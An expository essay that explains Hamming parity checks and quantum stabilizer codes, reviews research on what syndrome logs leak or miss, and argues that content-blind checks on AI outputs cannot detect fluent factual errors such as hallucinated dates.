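# Content-blind error checks for AI outputs: what quantum stabilizer measurement offers private monitoring, and where it fails

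## How a parity check finds an error without reading the message

Error correction protects information that is stored, sent or processed on unreliable equipment. It adds structure to the information in advance, so that a fault breaks the structure and becomes visible. Quantum error correction does this for quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, are far more fragile than ordinary bits. Its main tool is the stabilizer, a joint measurement on several qubits that gives the same known result on every correctly encoded state, whatever data the state carries. Any other result means a fault has occurred. In the ideal case, the result contains no information about the data.

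Companies, regulators and outside auditors face a related problem when they want to know whether a deployed AI model is producing faulty output. They usually find out by reading the output, which users may have good reasons to keep private. A check that worked on text the way a stabilizer works on qubits would flag the fault without exposing the conversation. No published system seems to apply the whole principle to AI, but several techniques share parts of it, such as checksums on a model's arithmetic, watermarks and comparisons between repeated answers. Judging them requires understanding why stabilizer measurement works, which is easiest to see with ordinary bits.

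### Parity checks on ordinary bits

Failures in early computers motivated Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950). Two machines that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Ground contained 8,900 relays between them and had two or three relay failures a day. The machines could detect these failures, but when they ran unattended on nights and weekends, a detected failure often halted the computation. Hamming wanted codes that also located the error, so that a machine could correct it and continue.

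The simplest code in Hamming's paper only detects errors. The sender adds one digit to a string of zeros and ones to make the total number of ones even. For example, 1011 becomes 10111. If noise flips any single digit, the number of ones becomes odd and the check fails. Two flips make the number even again, so the damaged string passes. Hamming calculated that a string long enough to suffer one error on average arrives intact about 37% of the time and with exactly two errors about 18% of the time.

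A test of this kind, on whether a chosen group of digits contains an even number of ones, is a parity check. Several overlapping checks can locate an error as well as detect it. In Hamming's seven-digit code, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry a four-digit message, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check digits. Each of the three checks covers the four positions that have a one in its row:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
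|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twos check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ones check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The block of zeros and ones is the parity-check matrix, H. Each column, read downwards, is its position number in binary, so column 5 is 101 and column 6 is 110.

A seven-digit string x is a codeword, meaning a validly encoded message, if it passes all three checks. In matrix notation, this condition is Hx = 0, with sums taken modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). Of the 128 possible strings, 16 pass, one for each four-digit message, and these 16 make up the code space. The list of check results, Hx, is called the syndrome.

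Suppose that the sender transmits a codeword c and noise flips some of its digits. Write the noise as a string e, with a one at each flipped position. The receiver gets c + e and computes

H(c + e) = Hc + He = 0 + He = He.

The syndrome depends only on the error, because the checks are linear and every codeword has syndrome zero. *Stabilizer Codes and Quantum Error Correction* (Gottesman, 1997) gives this derivation before turning to the quantum theory.

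For example, flipping position 5 of 0000000, the codeword for the message 0000, gives 0000100. Its syndrome is column 5 of the matrix, 101, which is five in binary. Flipping the same position of 1110000, the codeword for the message 1000, gives 1110100. This string has ones at positions 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its syndrome is 001 + 010 + 011 + 101. The first three terms cancel, leaving 101 again. Somebody who saw only the syndrome could say which digit to flip back but would learn nothing about which of the sixteen messages the sender had chosen.

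The same cancellation lets some errors go undetected. Suppose the noise is 1110000, so that positions 1, 2 and 3 flip together. The syndrome is then 000. A receiver who should have got 0000000 gets 1110000, finds nothing wrong and reads the message as 1000. If the sender had transmitted 0111100, the codeword for 1100, the receiver would get 1001100, the codeword for 0100, and again find nothing wrong. An error that turns one codeword into another is called a logical error. The code's parity checks cannot detect it, because the received string is also a valid codeword.

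The distance of a code is the smallest number of symbols an error must affect to corrupt the encoded message undetectably, which is called a logical error. *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2025) defines distance this way for both ordinary and quantum codes. A code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Hamming's seven-digit code has distance three, so it can correct one error.

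If two digits are flipped, the receiver's correction can add a third error. Flips at positions 1 and 2 give the syndrome 001 + 010 = 011, the same as a single flip at position 3. The receiver therefore flips position 3, which produces the logical error 1110000. To prevent this, Hamming added an eighth digit that makes the total number of 1s even. After two flips the total is still even but other checks fail, so the receiver knows not to attempt a correction. Larger errors can still get through.

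### The same check on qubits

A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, such as two energy levels of an ion. It can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that was observed, and the original a and b are lost. Bradshaw, Dale and Evans (2025), in *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction with Stabilizer Codes*, treat this disturbance as a postulate of the theory and do not try to explain its mechanism.

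This rules out the obvious ways to protect a qubit. An engineer cannot read the qubit now and then to see whether it has changed. The engineer also cannot keep spare copies, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. A device that copied |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly would act on each term of a superposition separately, turning a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. The result is a joint state in which neither qubit has a state of its own, rather than two independent copies.

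Such a joint state is useless as a backup, but it is good for error correction. The three-qubit code stores a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. With ordinary bits, one would then read all three and take a majority vote. Terhal (2013) points out in *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories* that doing this with qubits would destroy the data, because reading them leaves three ordinary bits and loses a and b. One can instead safely measure whether neighbouring qubits agree.

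Physicists write these comparisons as Z1Z2 and Z2Z3. The operation Z leaves |0⟩ alone and multiplies |1⟩ by −1. Z1Z2 applies Z to the first two qubits, so the result is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. It gives +1 on |000⟩ and (−1)(−1) = +1 on |111⟩. Measuring Z1Z2 on a|000⟩ + b|111⟩ therefore gives +1 for every a and b, and leaves the state unchanged. The same is true of Z2Z3. These two measurements are the stabilizers of the code, and the states on which both give +1 form its code space.

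In the laboratory, the comparison uses a helper qubit, or ancilla, which starts in |0⟩. One gate flips the helper if the first data qubit is 1, and a second gate flips it if the second data qubit is 1. Neither gate flips the helper in the |000⟩ part of the state, and both flip it in the |111⟩ part, which returns it to 0. Because the helper is 0 in both parts, the engineer can measure it without disturbing the data.

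If the first data qubit flips, the state becomes a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. In both parts, exactly one of the first two qubits is 1, so the helper flips once and reads 1. This reveals the fault without changing a or b. The table shows the results for this and other faults, and the repair that a decoder (the program that turns syndromes into corrections) would choose if it assumed at most one flip.

| Fault | Z1Z2 | Z2Z3 | Repair | State of the data afterwards |
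|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | None | Intact |
| Qubit 1 flips | −1 | +1 | Flip qubit 1 | Restored |
| Qubit 2 flips | −1 | −1 | Flip qubit 2 | Restored |
| Qubit 3 flips | +1 | −1 | Flip qubit 3 | Restored |
| Qubits 1 and 2 flip | +1 | −1 | Flip qubit 3 | a and b swapped |
| All three flip | +1 | +1 | None | a and b swapped |
| Phase error on any one qubit | +1 | +1 | None | Sign of b reversed |

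*Quantum Error Correction for Beginners* (Devitt, Munro and Nemoto, 2009) traces the flip errors through the circuit in the same way, and its tables also list a flip of all three qubits as "No Error". This triple flip is the quantum counterpart of 1110000 in Hamming's code.

The phase error in the last row has no counterpart in ordinary bits. It turns a|000⟩ + b|111⟩ into a|000⟩ − b|111⟩. The qubits still agree, so both comparisons still give +1. But the sign is part of the data. When a and b are equal, reversing it produces a state that a suitable measurement could always distinguish from the original. A single phase error can therefore change the data undetected, so the three-qubit scheme has distance one as a full quantum code, even though flips alone go undetected only when all three qubits flip.

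Peter Shor's nine-qubit code, the first to deal with both kinds of error, arranges its qubits in three blocks of three. Of the eight checks Gottesman lists for it, six compare qubits within a block to catch flips, and two compare the signs of whole blocks to catch phase errors. Comparison matters here too, because measuring a block's sign directly would reveal the encoded data and destroy a superposition. Together the eight checks are enough to correct any error on a single qubit. Gottesman also builds a seven-qubit code from a Hamming matrix, using the matrix's rows once to check for flips and again to check for phase errors.

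These cases follow a general rule. Two quantum operations commute if their order makes no difference, and swapping the order of two basic flip or phase operations either changes nothing or introduces a factor of −1. If swapping an error with a check introduces a −1, the error reverses the check's result, and the measurement detects it. An error that commutes with every check goes undetected. Some undetected errors are harmless because they are products of checks and leave every encoded state unchanged, and the rest are logical errors. A flip of all three qubits, for example, commutes with Z1Z2 because each of the two qubits being compared contributes a factor of −1, and the two factors cancel.

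Stored data can therefore decay even when every check passes. Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues (2026) simulated the three-qubit code over 60 rounds of correction in *Quantum error correction and biological error correction*, a structural comparison of quantum codes with error handling in neurons. Each qubit flipped with probability 0.02 per round. Every round of correction returned the state exactly to the code space, so all checks passed, but the stored state slowly drifted from the original because two or three qubits occasionally flipped in the same round. At that flip rate, this happens in about 0.12% of rounds, compared with a 2% chance of a flip for an unprotected qubit. The code is well worth using, but a clean syndrome is evidence only about the likely errors.

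### Why quantum codes have to be blind

In Hamming's code blindness is a by-product of the algebra. The receiver may read the digits as often as it likes, and nothing happens to them. In a quantum code the checks have to be blind or the code does not work. Gottesman states the requirement in one equation, which he credits to Knill and Laflamme and to Bennett and colleagues. For any two basis codewords ψi and ψj, and any two errors Ea and Eb that the code should correct,

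⟨ψi|Ea†Eb|ψj⟩ = Cab δij,

where δij is one if i and j are the same and zero otherwise. The left-hand side measures the overlap between one codeword damaged by Ea and another damaged by Eb. When the codewords differ, the overlap must be zero, or the decoder might take one damaged message for another. When they are the same, the overlap may depend on the errors (hence Cab) and must not depend on which codeword it is. If it did, the measurement that identifies the error would also give away something about the data, and would disturb any superposition of codewords.

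The three-qubit code breaks this condition for phase errors. Let Ea be "no error" and Eb a phase error on the first qubit. The overlap is then +1 for |000⟩ and −1 for |111⟩, the same values one would get by reading the first qubit directly. Devitt and colleagues show the physical meaning of this match with a model in which a qubit's surroundings flip whenever the qubit is 1. The surroundings then hold a record of the qubit's value, and the superposition decays into the equivalent of a coin toss even if nobody reads that record. A data leak is therefore itself a fault on quantum hardware, whereas an ordinary computer can leak an entire text without damaging it.

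Measurement also helps correct errors. Real disturbances are seldom clean flips; a qubit more often rotates by a small angle. When the engineer measures the checks, the state collapses to one that is either almost free of error or has an identifiable flip. Devitt and colleagues calculate that a rotation by a small angle ε reduces an unprotected qubit's accuracy by about ε². In the three-qubit code, after a round in which the checks find nothing, the loss is about ε⁶. For an angle of 0.1, this reduces the loss from about one part in a hundred to about one in a million. Checks on text have no such effect, because measuring a property of a sentence does not make the sentence more correct.

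### What the design relies on, and where AI text differs

Both kinds of code depend on four conditions:

- The designer knows the code space in advance.
- The encoder adds the redundancy before the fault occurs.
- The checks commute with the logical operations, so that a legitimate change to the message leaves every result as it was.
- Most errors affect few symbols, and they strike independently of one another.

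Ordinary text from a language model does not obviously have a code space. Hamming could list his sixteen codewords and test for them with a matrix of 21 digits, but nobody has such a rule for correct answers to questions. A model that writes "the meeting is on Thursday" when it should have written "the meeting is on Tuesday" has still produced a valid English sentence. In coding terms, changing one word has turned one codeword into another, so the distance is a single word, and many of the mistakes that matter most to users are logical errors from the start.

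Some ordinary text has redundancy that can reveal errors. English spelling is redundant enough that a reader can repair most typing errors. A strict data format requires matching brackets, so a program can check them whatever the file is about. Both kinds of redundancy concern the form of the text, so a well-formed file can still contain a wrong number in every field.

Check digits also have to be computed before the error occurs. Hamming's encoder computes them from a correct message. A language model makes factual mistakes while writing its answer, so there is no earlier, correct version from which to compute them. A checksum added to the finished answer could detect later damage in storage or transmission, but not a mistake the answer already contained. Checksums are better suited to some other parts of an AI system, notably the matrix products inside the model, because engineers can add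 them to the inputs before the multiplication starts.

The requirement that checks commute with logical operations is harder to get around, because it also keeps the message private. In Hamming's code, adding any nonzero codeword to the string changes the message but not the syndrome. In the three-qubit code, the logical operations are a flip of all three qubits and a phase error on one, and both comparisons commute with both operations. By contrast, the result of a filter for dangerous instructions or insults is supposed to change when the meaning changes. A check that ignores all changes of meaning will miss a fault that lies in the meaning itself. To catch such faults, a monitor has to use checks that reveal something about the meaning, or find some other trace that the fault leaves.

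Gottesman mostly assumes that errors affect different qubits independently. If each qubit fails with a small probability ε, the chance of more than t errors is of the order of ε to the power t + 1, which is negligible once t is large enough. Some correlation is tolerable if the probability of joint errors still falls this quickly as the number of affected qubits grows. Otherwise the redundancy loses its value. With independent flips at 2% each, all three qubits of the small code flip together about eight times in a million. A power surge that flipped all three in one round out of a thousand would be over a hundred times as common, and the checks would not detect it. Similarly, the value of comparing several answers from the same language model depends on how far the answers share their mistakes.

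### Blind results and blind checkers

"Without reading the message" can describe a check's result or the party that runs the check. A result is blind if, when no fault is present, its distribution is the same whatever the content is. A checker is blind if it runs the check without ever holding the content in readable form. From here on, a content-blind check is one with a blind result, whether or not the checker is blind.

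The three parities in Hamming's code don't reveal the message, since every undamaged codeword gives 000. But the machine that computes them needs all seven digits, and it could read the message from those. This did no harm in a relay computer, which already held the data, but it would matter a great deal if an outside company computed parities on its customers' conversations. The customers could instead compute the syndrome on their own devices and send the company only its three digits. The company would then not see the conversations, but it would have to trust the devices to send the correct syndrome, and a device that always sent 000 would look faultless.

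A blind checker can also return a result that reveals private content. Suppose a server runs a classifier on encrypted text without holding the key, and returns an encrypted answer that an auditor can open. If the answer is "this conversation concerns a medical condition", the auditor has learned something private even though the server could not read the text.

The distinction matters somewhat even in the quantum circuit. The helper qubit ends up holding only the parity, but it collects the parity in steps, and after the first gate it holds the value of the first data qubit. Terhal warns that this partial information must not leak while the circuit is running, because a leak would damage the encoded state. With ordinary text, however, a monitor can read an intermediate value without changing the text, so privacy has to come from encryption or from trust in whoever runs the check.

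The definition includes the words "when no fault is present" because the error may depend on the message, even though the syndrome depends only on the error. Suppose the relay for position 5 in Hamming's code sticks at 0. A codeword with a 0 there is unaffected and gives the syndrome 000, while a codeword with a 1 there has that digit flipped and gives 101. Position 5 is a message digit, so anyone who knows about the stuck relay can read that digit from each message's syndrome. Quantum hardware has such faults too. Gottesman describes ions that decay from the excited state to the ground state, an error that can happen only to the part of a superposition in which the ion is excited. Data-dependent faults like this are one way real syndromes can leak information about the data.

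## Proofs and measurements of what quantum syndromes hide, leak and miss

The more accurately a code allows the stored state to be recovered, the less the syndrome and other records left outside that state can reveal about it.

### Recovery and privacy are two sides of one condition

Some early doubts about large quantum computers rested on the belief that repairing a quantum state requires knowing it exactly, which would destroy it. Knill and Laflamme (1995), in *A Theory of Quantum Error-Correcting Codes*, worked out what a repair actually requires. Take a code that stores one qubit, with |0L⟩ and |1L⟩ as its encoded 0 and 1, and let Aa and Ab be any two errors the code should correct. Perfect recovery is possible if and only if, for every such pair,

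⟨0L|Aa†Ab|1L⟩ = 0 and ⟨0L|Aa†Ab|0L⟩ = ⟨1L|Aa†Ab|1L⟩.

This is the one-qubit case of Gottesman's equation: a damaged 0 must never overlap with a damaged 1, and the errors must affect both codewords in the same way. Rayan (2026), in *Rethinking Quantum Circuits*, gives the general condition in a more compact form,

P Ea†Eb P = cab P,

where P is the projection onto the code space and cab is a number. Within the code space, comparing two errors amounts to multiplying by a number that is the same for every encoded state.

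Rayan explains the condition in terms of the qubits' surroundings. Suppose error Ea leaves the surroundings in state |a⟩. If the stored state is ψ, the overlaps ⟨ψ|Ea†Eb|ψ⟩ determine the state of the surroundings afterwards. When every overlap equals cab, that state is the same for all ψ. The surroundings may then record which error happened, but they hold no information about the data.

*Complementarity of Private and Correctable Subsystems in Quantum Cryptography and Error Correction* (Kretschmann, Kribs and Spekkens, 2007) turned this into a general theorem, known as correctability-privacy duality. Any noise can be described as a reversible interaction between a system and its surroundings. Someone who holds only the system sees the noisy output, while the complementary channel describes what someone who holds only the surroundings sees. Data can be perfectly recovered from the system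 exactly when the surroundings' final state does not depend on the data.

Their example uses two qubits and a phase error that strikes the first qubit half the time. An engineer who keeps the first qubit in |0⟩ can store data safely in the second, because a phase error does nothing to |0⟩. The surroundings do pick up information about the first qubit, but that qubit is always |0⟩, so the surroundings end up in the same state whatever the second qubit holds.

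The theorem also covers imperfect recovery. If the recovery error is ε, the surroundings' output is within 2√ε of one that ignores the data. This distance is measured in the diamond norm, which allows for the best possible test. Two processes a distance δ apart can be told apart in a single use with probability at most 1/2 + δ/4. A recovery error of one in a million therefore limits an eavesdropper to guessing correctly at most 50.05% of the time. *Quantum Subsystems* (2014) shows that the duality fails in the most general setting but holds again in a suitably larger state space.

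*Coherent error threshold for quantum LDPC codes* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the duality in the opposite direction to study coherent errors, such as the small unwanted rotations that a miscalibrated control pulse produces. A rotation is reversible and sends no information to the surroundings, so information about the data can leak only through the syndrome. If the syndrome's distribution does not depend on the data, exact recovery is possible. If it depends on them slightly, the size of that dependence limits the recovery error. Assuming perfect checks, the paper uses this to prove that, for a broad family of codes, the recovery error falls exponentially with code distance once the rotations are weak enough.

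### Why ideal syndromes are the same for 0 and 1

For a stabilizer code without noise, blindness takes one line to prove. The logical flip X̄ turns |0L⟩ into |1L⟩, is its own inverse, and commutes with every check. If Πs is the projection for syndrome s, then

P(s | 1L) = ⟨0L|X̄ Πs X̄|0L⟩ = ⟨0L|Πs|0L⟩ = P(s | 0L).

The argument still holds under random flips and phase errors. Moving X̄ past such an error changes at most the sign of the state, which does not affect probabilities. Under this noise, a syndrome log of any length therefore has the same distribution whether the stored value is 0 or 1.

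Shen and Zhong (2026), in *Execution-transcript privacy for fault-tolerant surface-code memories*, point out that this makes some reassuring simulations uninformative. They trained a classifier on the full syndrome record of a simulated surface code, a grid of qubits in which each check covers a few neighbours. The simulated noise consisted of random flips and phase errors, so no classifier could have done better than chance. Theirs did no better at distances 3, 5 and 7, and they count the result only as a test of their software.

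### Decay breaks the symmetry

The decay that Gottesman describes in ions is a different matter. In its standard model, amplitude damping, a qubit in |1⟩ drops to |0⟩ with probability γ in each round, while a qubit in |0⟩ stays where it is. Two operators describe the process:

K0 = |0⟩⟨0| + √(1 − γ) |1⟩⟨1| and K1 = √γ |0⟩⟨1|.

K1 represents decay, and K0 represents no decay. Because the noise affects 0 and 1 differently, applying the logical flip before the noise is no longer equivalent to applying it afterward, so the proof of blindness fails.

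Shen and Zhong ask what this would reveal to a cloud provider that runs a customer's encoded qubit honestly and keeps the control logs but never sees the final answer. They measure the leak by total variation (TV). To compute it, they take the absolute difference between each possible log's probability when the stored value is 0 and when it is 1, add up these differences, and halve the sum. TV is 0 if the log doesn't help distinguish the two values and 1 if it always identifies the stored one. If both values are equally likely, the best possible guess from the log is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

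The repetition code, the three-qubit code extended to n qubits, does badly. A stored 0 is |00…0⟩, which cannot decay, so its log is always clean. A stored 1 is |11…1⟩, and as soon as one qubit decays it disagrees with a neighbour and a check fails. Over T rounds there are nT opportunities for this, so

TV = 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿᵀ − (a term of order γⁿ) ≈ nTγ.

The small subtracted term accounts for the case in which all the qubits decay in the same round and the checks pass again. With n = 3, T = 2 and γ = 0.0001, the leak is about 0.0006. Adding qubits improves protection against flips but increases this leak.

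Shen and Zhong define the Z-distance, dZ, as the number of qubits one would have to read to learn the stored value. In the repetition code it is one, because any single qubit reveals the value. They prove that under amplitude damping the syndromes cannot leak the stored value at any order below γ to the power dZ. This is because any group of fewer than dZ qubits has the same pattern of zeros and ones, on average, for both codewords, so decays within the group look the same for both.

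The phase-flip code compares the signs of neighbouring qubits instead of their values. With three qubits, its encoded 0 is an equal superposition of 000, 011, 101 and 110, and its encoded 1 is an equal superposition of 111, 100, 010 and 001. The stored value is the parity of the whole string, so an observer must read all three qubits to find it. The code's syndromes leak nothing under damping, however large γ is and however many rounds the log covers. Each check is a product of two X operators, and one round of damping multiplies its average by 1 − γ for both codewords.

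The checks do not detect the difference between the damped states, even though a direct measurement of the three qubits after one round at γ = 0.1 could distinguish them with about 92% accuracy. If the log also records which qubits decayed in each round, the leak returns at order γ³.

| Code | Qubits needed to read the stored value | Rounds | Total variation at γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 3 qubits | 1 | 2 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
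| Repetition, 5 qubits | 1 | 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Four-qubit code, distance 2 | 2 | 2 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Surface code, distance 3 | 3 | 1 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| Phase-flip, 3 qubits, syndromes only | 3 | Any | 0 |
| Phase-flip, 3 qubits, syndromes and decay record | 3 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |

The repetition and phase-flip codes both have distance one as full quantum codes, so the duality gives no guarantee for either. Yet the repetition code leaks the stored value at first order, while the phase-flip code's syndromes do not leak it at all. This is possible because the duality concerns every possible encoded state, including superpositions, whereas the table covers only whether the qubit held 0 or 1. The phase-flip code keeps that value private but protects the full state badly, because a record of one qubit's sign would be enough to distinguish some of its superpositions.

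### A test on a 156-qubit processor

Shen and Zhong then measured the leak on an IBM superconducting processor with 156 qubits. They chose the repetition code because, in theory, it leaks the most. For lengths from 3 to 21 qubits, they ran as many rounds as there were qubits and prepared each stored value 20,000 times. They trained a classifier on half of the runs to guess the value from the syndromes alone, used a quarter to choose the model and its decision threshold, and scored it on the rest. Since a better classifier might exist, the score gives a lower limit on the total variation.

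In the first session, all the runs storing 0 came before those storing 1, so a slow drift in the hardware could have passed for a leak. The authors repeated three of the lengths in random order. At 7 qubits the lower limit on the leak fell from 0.880 to 0.660, which suggests that drift had inflated the original figure. At 21 qubits it fell only from 0.949 to 0.927, a level at which an observer can guess the stored value correctly at least 96% of the time. As a control, they also prepared the same value twice under two different labels. The total variation between the labels was at most 0.051, while the real leak on the same qubits with the same exposure was at least 0.267.

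A separate experiment tested whether decay was the cause by making the qubits in a five-qubit code wait up to 35 microseconds longer before a single round of checks. This raised γ from about 0.017 to 0.116. At the three longest waits, the measured total variation was 0.175, 0.284 and 0.431, while the formula, with nothing fitted to these data, gives 0.186, 0.301 and 0.461. At the two shortest waits, the classifier recovered only 43% and 69% of the predicted signal, so the agreement holds only where the leak is fairly large. I find this the most convincing part of the hardware evidence because it varies the suspected cause and keeps the code the same.

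On the same chip, the lower limit was 0.358 for a three-qubit repetition code and 0.032 for a distance-3 surface code, close to the 0.023 that shuffled labels can produce by chance. The surface-code result fits the theory but does not confirm it, because that circuit needed 1,125 two-qubit gates, compared with 48 for the repetition code, and the extra noise may have masked a leak.

The paper's main theorem also leaves open whether a surface code leaks on this processor. It proves that the log's dependence on the stored state shrinks exponentially with code distance, provided that errors are weak enough for a mathematical series to converge. On the most generous assumptions, the error strength had to be below 0.0041. The processor's calibration data gave 0.089, which is 21.5 times the limit, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

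One secret random bit per run can remove the repetition code's signal. The customer draws the bit before each run and, if it is 1, stores the opposite value, then undoes the flip when the answer comes back. A stored 0 and a stored 1 now produce the same mixture of logs, so the total variation is zero by construction as long as the bit stays secret. On the processor, the classifier's score fell to chance at six of the seven lengths. The flip has to be physical, because relabelling the value in software doesn't change how the qubits decay. It also hides only the choice between 0 and 1, and hiding an arbitrary superposition takes a larger set of random operations.

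The method needs no extra two-qubit gates, but it raises the failure rate for one stored value while lowering it for the other. With three qubits, the unprotected memory failed in 0.03% of runs for a stored 0 and 3.5% for a stored 1. With the method, both failed in about 1.5%. The original gap leaked information, because an observer who saw only the failure rates could have worked out which value was stored.

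### Other records around the computation

Some records are meant to reveal data. Lattice surgery, for example, operates on two surface-code blocks by temporarily joining them and measuring whether their logical values agree. This is a logical measurement, though its result looks like any other entry in the syndrome log. In Shen and Zhong's simulations, the measurement's error rate fell from 0.65% at distance 3 to 0.022% at distance 11. A larger distance therefore makes this deliberate disclosure more reliable, though it also makes accidental leaks rarer.

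A log can also expose the program while hiding the data. *Anticipating decoder side-channel attacks in fault-tolerant quantum computers* (Shukla, Browne and Nishio, 2026) considers an outside vendor whose decoder works correctly but who is curious about the customer's work. Different logical gates leave different patterns in the syndromes. A logical Hadamard gate, for example, exchanges flip and phase errors, so errors that were triggering one kind of check start triggering the other. A gate between two blocks produces related failures in both.

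In their simulations, a simple classifier usually recognised the Hadamard gate, the phase gate and the lattice-surgery version of a two-block gate. It could not tell apart the logical X, Y and Z gates, which act on the same qubits and leave the same pattern when flip and phase errors are equally common. Even with imperfect guesses, the estimated gate counts differed between algorithms, rising and falling periodically for one and peaking in the middle for the quantum Fourier transform. They have not tried the attack on real hardware, but they advise treating syndrome data as sensitive. Withholding the program from the decoder also has a drawback, because a decoder that knows which gates are running can correct errors better.

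The statistics can even identify the machine: *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) uses them to check which quantum computer ran a circuit.

A claim that a monitor is private therefore has to specify the faults it allows for and every record an observer can see. Proving that the check results are blind is not enough if the same observer also receives error rates, repair logs or, in an AI service, the timing and size of messages.

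### A fault that the syndromes cannot show

A monitor has to notice the faults that matter as well as protect privacy. In *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, Özgüler (2026) examines when a quantum computer should accept an automated adviser's proposed change to its correction rule, and describes a case in which the syndromes lack the one fact needed for a good repair.

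The example is a toric code, a surface code whose grid wraps around at the edges, with 18 physical qubits. In every round, a miscalibration rotates each qubit by the same small angle θ. The checks then run without error, and a standard decoder applies the correction with the fewest flips. Özgüler proves that rotations by +θ and −θ give exactly the same distribution of syndrome histories, for every stored state and any number of rounds.

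A single qubit shows why this might happen. The rotation turns |0⟩ into

cos(θ/2)|0⟩ − i sin(θ/2)|1⟩,

so the chance of finding it flipped is sin²(θ/2), whichever way it turned. The direction appears only in the sign of an amplitude, and squaring removes it. In a code the result is less obvious, because several error patterns can share a syndrome and their amplitudes interfere. The proof shows that the direction still cancels out in toric codes of odd distance.

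The direction matters for the repair, though. Each round of correction leaves a slight rotation of the encoded data, and over many rounds these add up. A table of extra corrections, one for each syndrome, can undo them if it assumes the right direction. Özgüler simulated 300 rounds at an angle of 0.10 radians and calculated the infidelity, which is zero when the data survive perfectly:

| Correction | Infidelity after 300 rounds |
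|---|---|
| Standard decoder only | 0.132 |
| Extra corrections, right direction | 0.0007 |
| Extra corrections, wrong direction | 0.414 |

The same table of corrections thus either reduces the error by a factor of almost 180 or triples it, and the engineer cannot tell from any syndrome log which will happen. This does not contradict Han and colleagues' bound on the best possible recovery, because that bound allows the repair to depend on the exact rotation, which the engineer here does not know. Although the log reveals nothing about the direction of the fault, it can leak a little about the stored data, because it depends on that data at order θ⁶ in a single round.

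The sign of the angle has to come from a different measurement. Özgüler proposes preparing known encoded states, exposing them to 100 rounds of the same noise, and then measuring the logical state directly. One of the two outcomes has a probability of 0.647 if the angle is +0.10 and 0.353 if it is −0.10, so in fifty runs it should occur about 32 or 18 times, respectively. The engineer cannot do this to a customer's data, because the measurement would disturb the data. The result is also useful only while the noise stays as it was during calibration, and the demonstration is a simulation with ideal checks.

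Longer logs help when the checks themselves are sometimes misread, because repetition averages out random measurement errors. In *Information dynamics in decohered quantum memory with repeated syndrome measurements*, Hauser, Bao and colleagues (2024) find that a surface code with such errors can preserve its data only if the number of rounds grows with the size of the code. But no amount of repetition can separate two faults that give every possible log the same probability. For an AI service, the nearest equivalent of a calibration state is a test question with a known answer, which an operator can read in full because it contains nobody's private information.

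## What theory says about checking an AI's answer without seeing its content

A blind check on an AI system's output misses faults for the same reason that Özgüler's syndrome logs could not show a rotation's direction, but the blind check misses a much larger class of faults.

### Why a blind check misses a fluent falsehood

Let V be the set of valid outputs, such as all correctly formatted dates. A check takes an output x and returns a result, and it may use random numbers to do so. If the result is blind, its distribution is the same for every x in V. The monitor raises an alarm only on certain results, so the probability of a false alarm, γ, is also the same for every valid output.

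Now suppose the system should have produced x but produced another valid output, x′. The check has only x′ to work on, so

P(alarm | x′) = P(alarm | x) = γ.

The chance of catching the fault, known as the power of the test, equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches half of these faults therefore also flags half of all correct outputs, and eliminating false alarms means catching none of the faults.

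Adding more checks does not help if their results are blind when taken together, which is a stricter condition than each result being blind separately. Suppose one check returns a random key and another returns the message encrypted with that key. Each result looks random, but anyone with both can read the message.

Making a check slightly less blind gives it only slightly more power. If the distributions of its result for x and x′ differ by a total variation distance of δ, its power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ. Shen and Zhong used the same quantity to measure a leak, so their measure also limits what a monitor can detect.

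*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proves a similar limit for differential privacy, a common privacy standard under which changing one entry in a database changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A test of which of two values an entry has, with false-alarm rate γ, then has power of at most γe^ε. If the database is a text and each entry is a word, this power is the chance of catching one wrong word. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that chance is at most 1.1% for ε = 0.1 and 2.7% for ε = 1. Catching the wrong word 90% of the time takes an ε of at least 4.5, which allows a result to be 90 times as likely with one word as with another. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some private mechanisms allow even less power than the general limit.

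Confident factual mistakes by language models are often faults of this kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. Its three answers, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, were all properly formed dates, but his birthday is in autumn. If any real date counts as valid, a blind check flags the wrong dates exactly as often as the right one. A check that flagged 01-01 more often, on the suspicion that it is a guess, would no longer be blind, because it would also flag correct answers more often for people born on New Year's Day.

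Kalai and colleagues contrast these mistakes with misspellings such as "Greatings", which a check of form can catch. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, factual mistakes are common in models that have had only initial training on a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### What lets a check do better

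The argument assumes that the wrong output still counts as valid and that the check uses no other information. A check can do better if either assumption fails.

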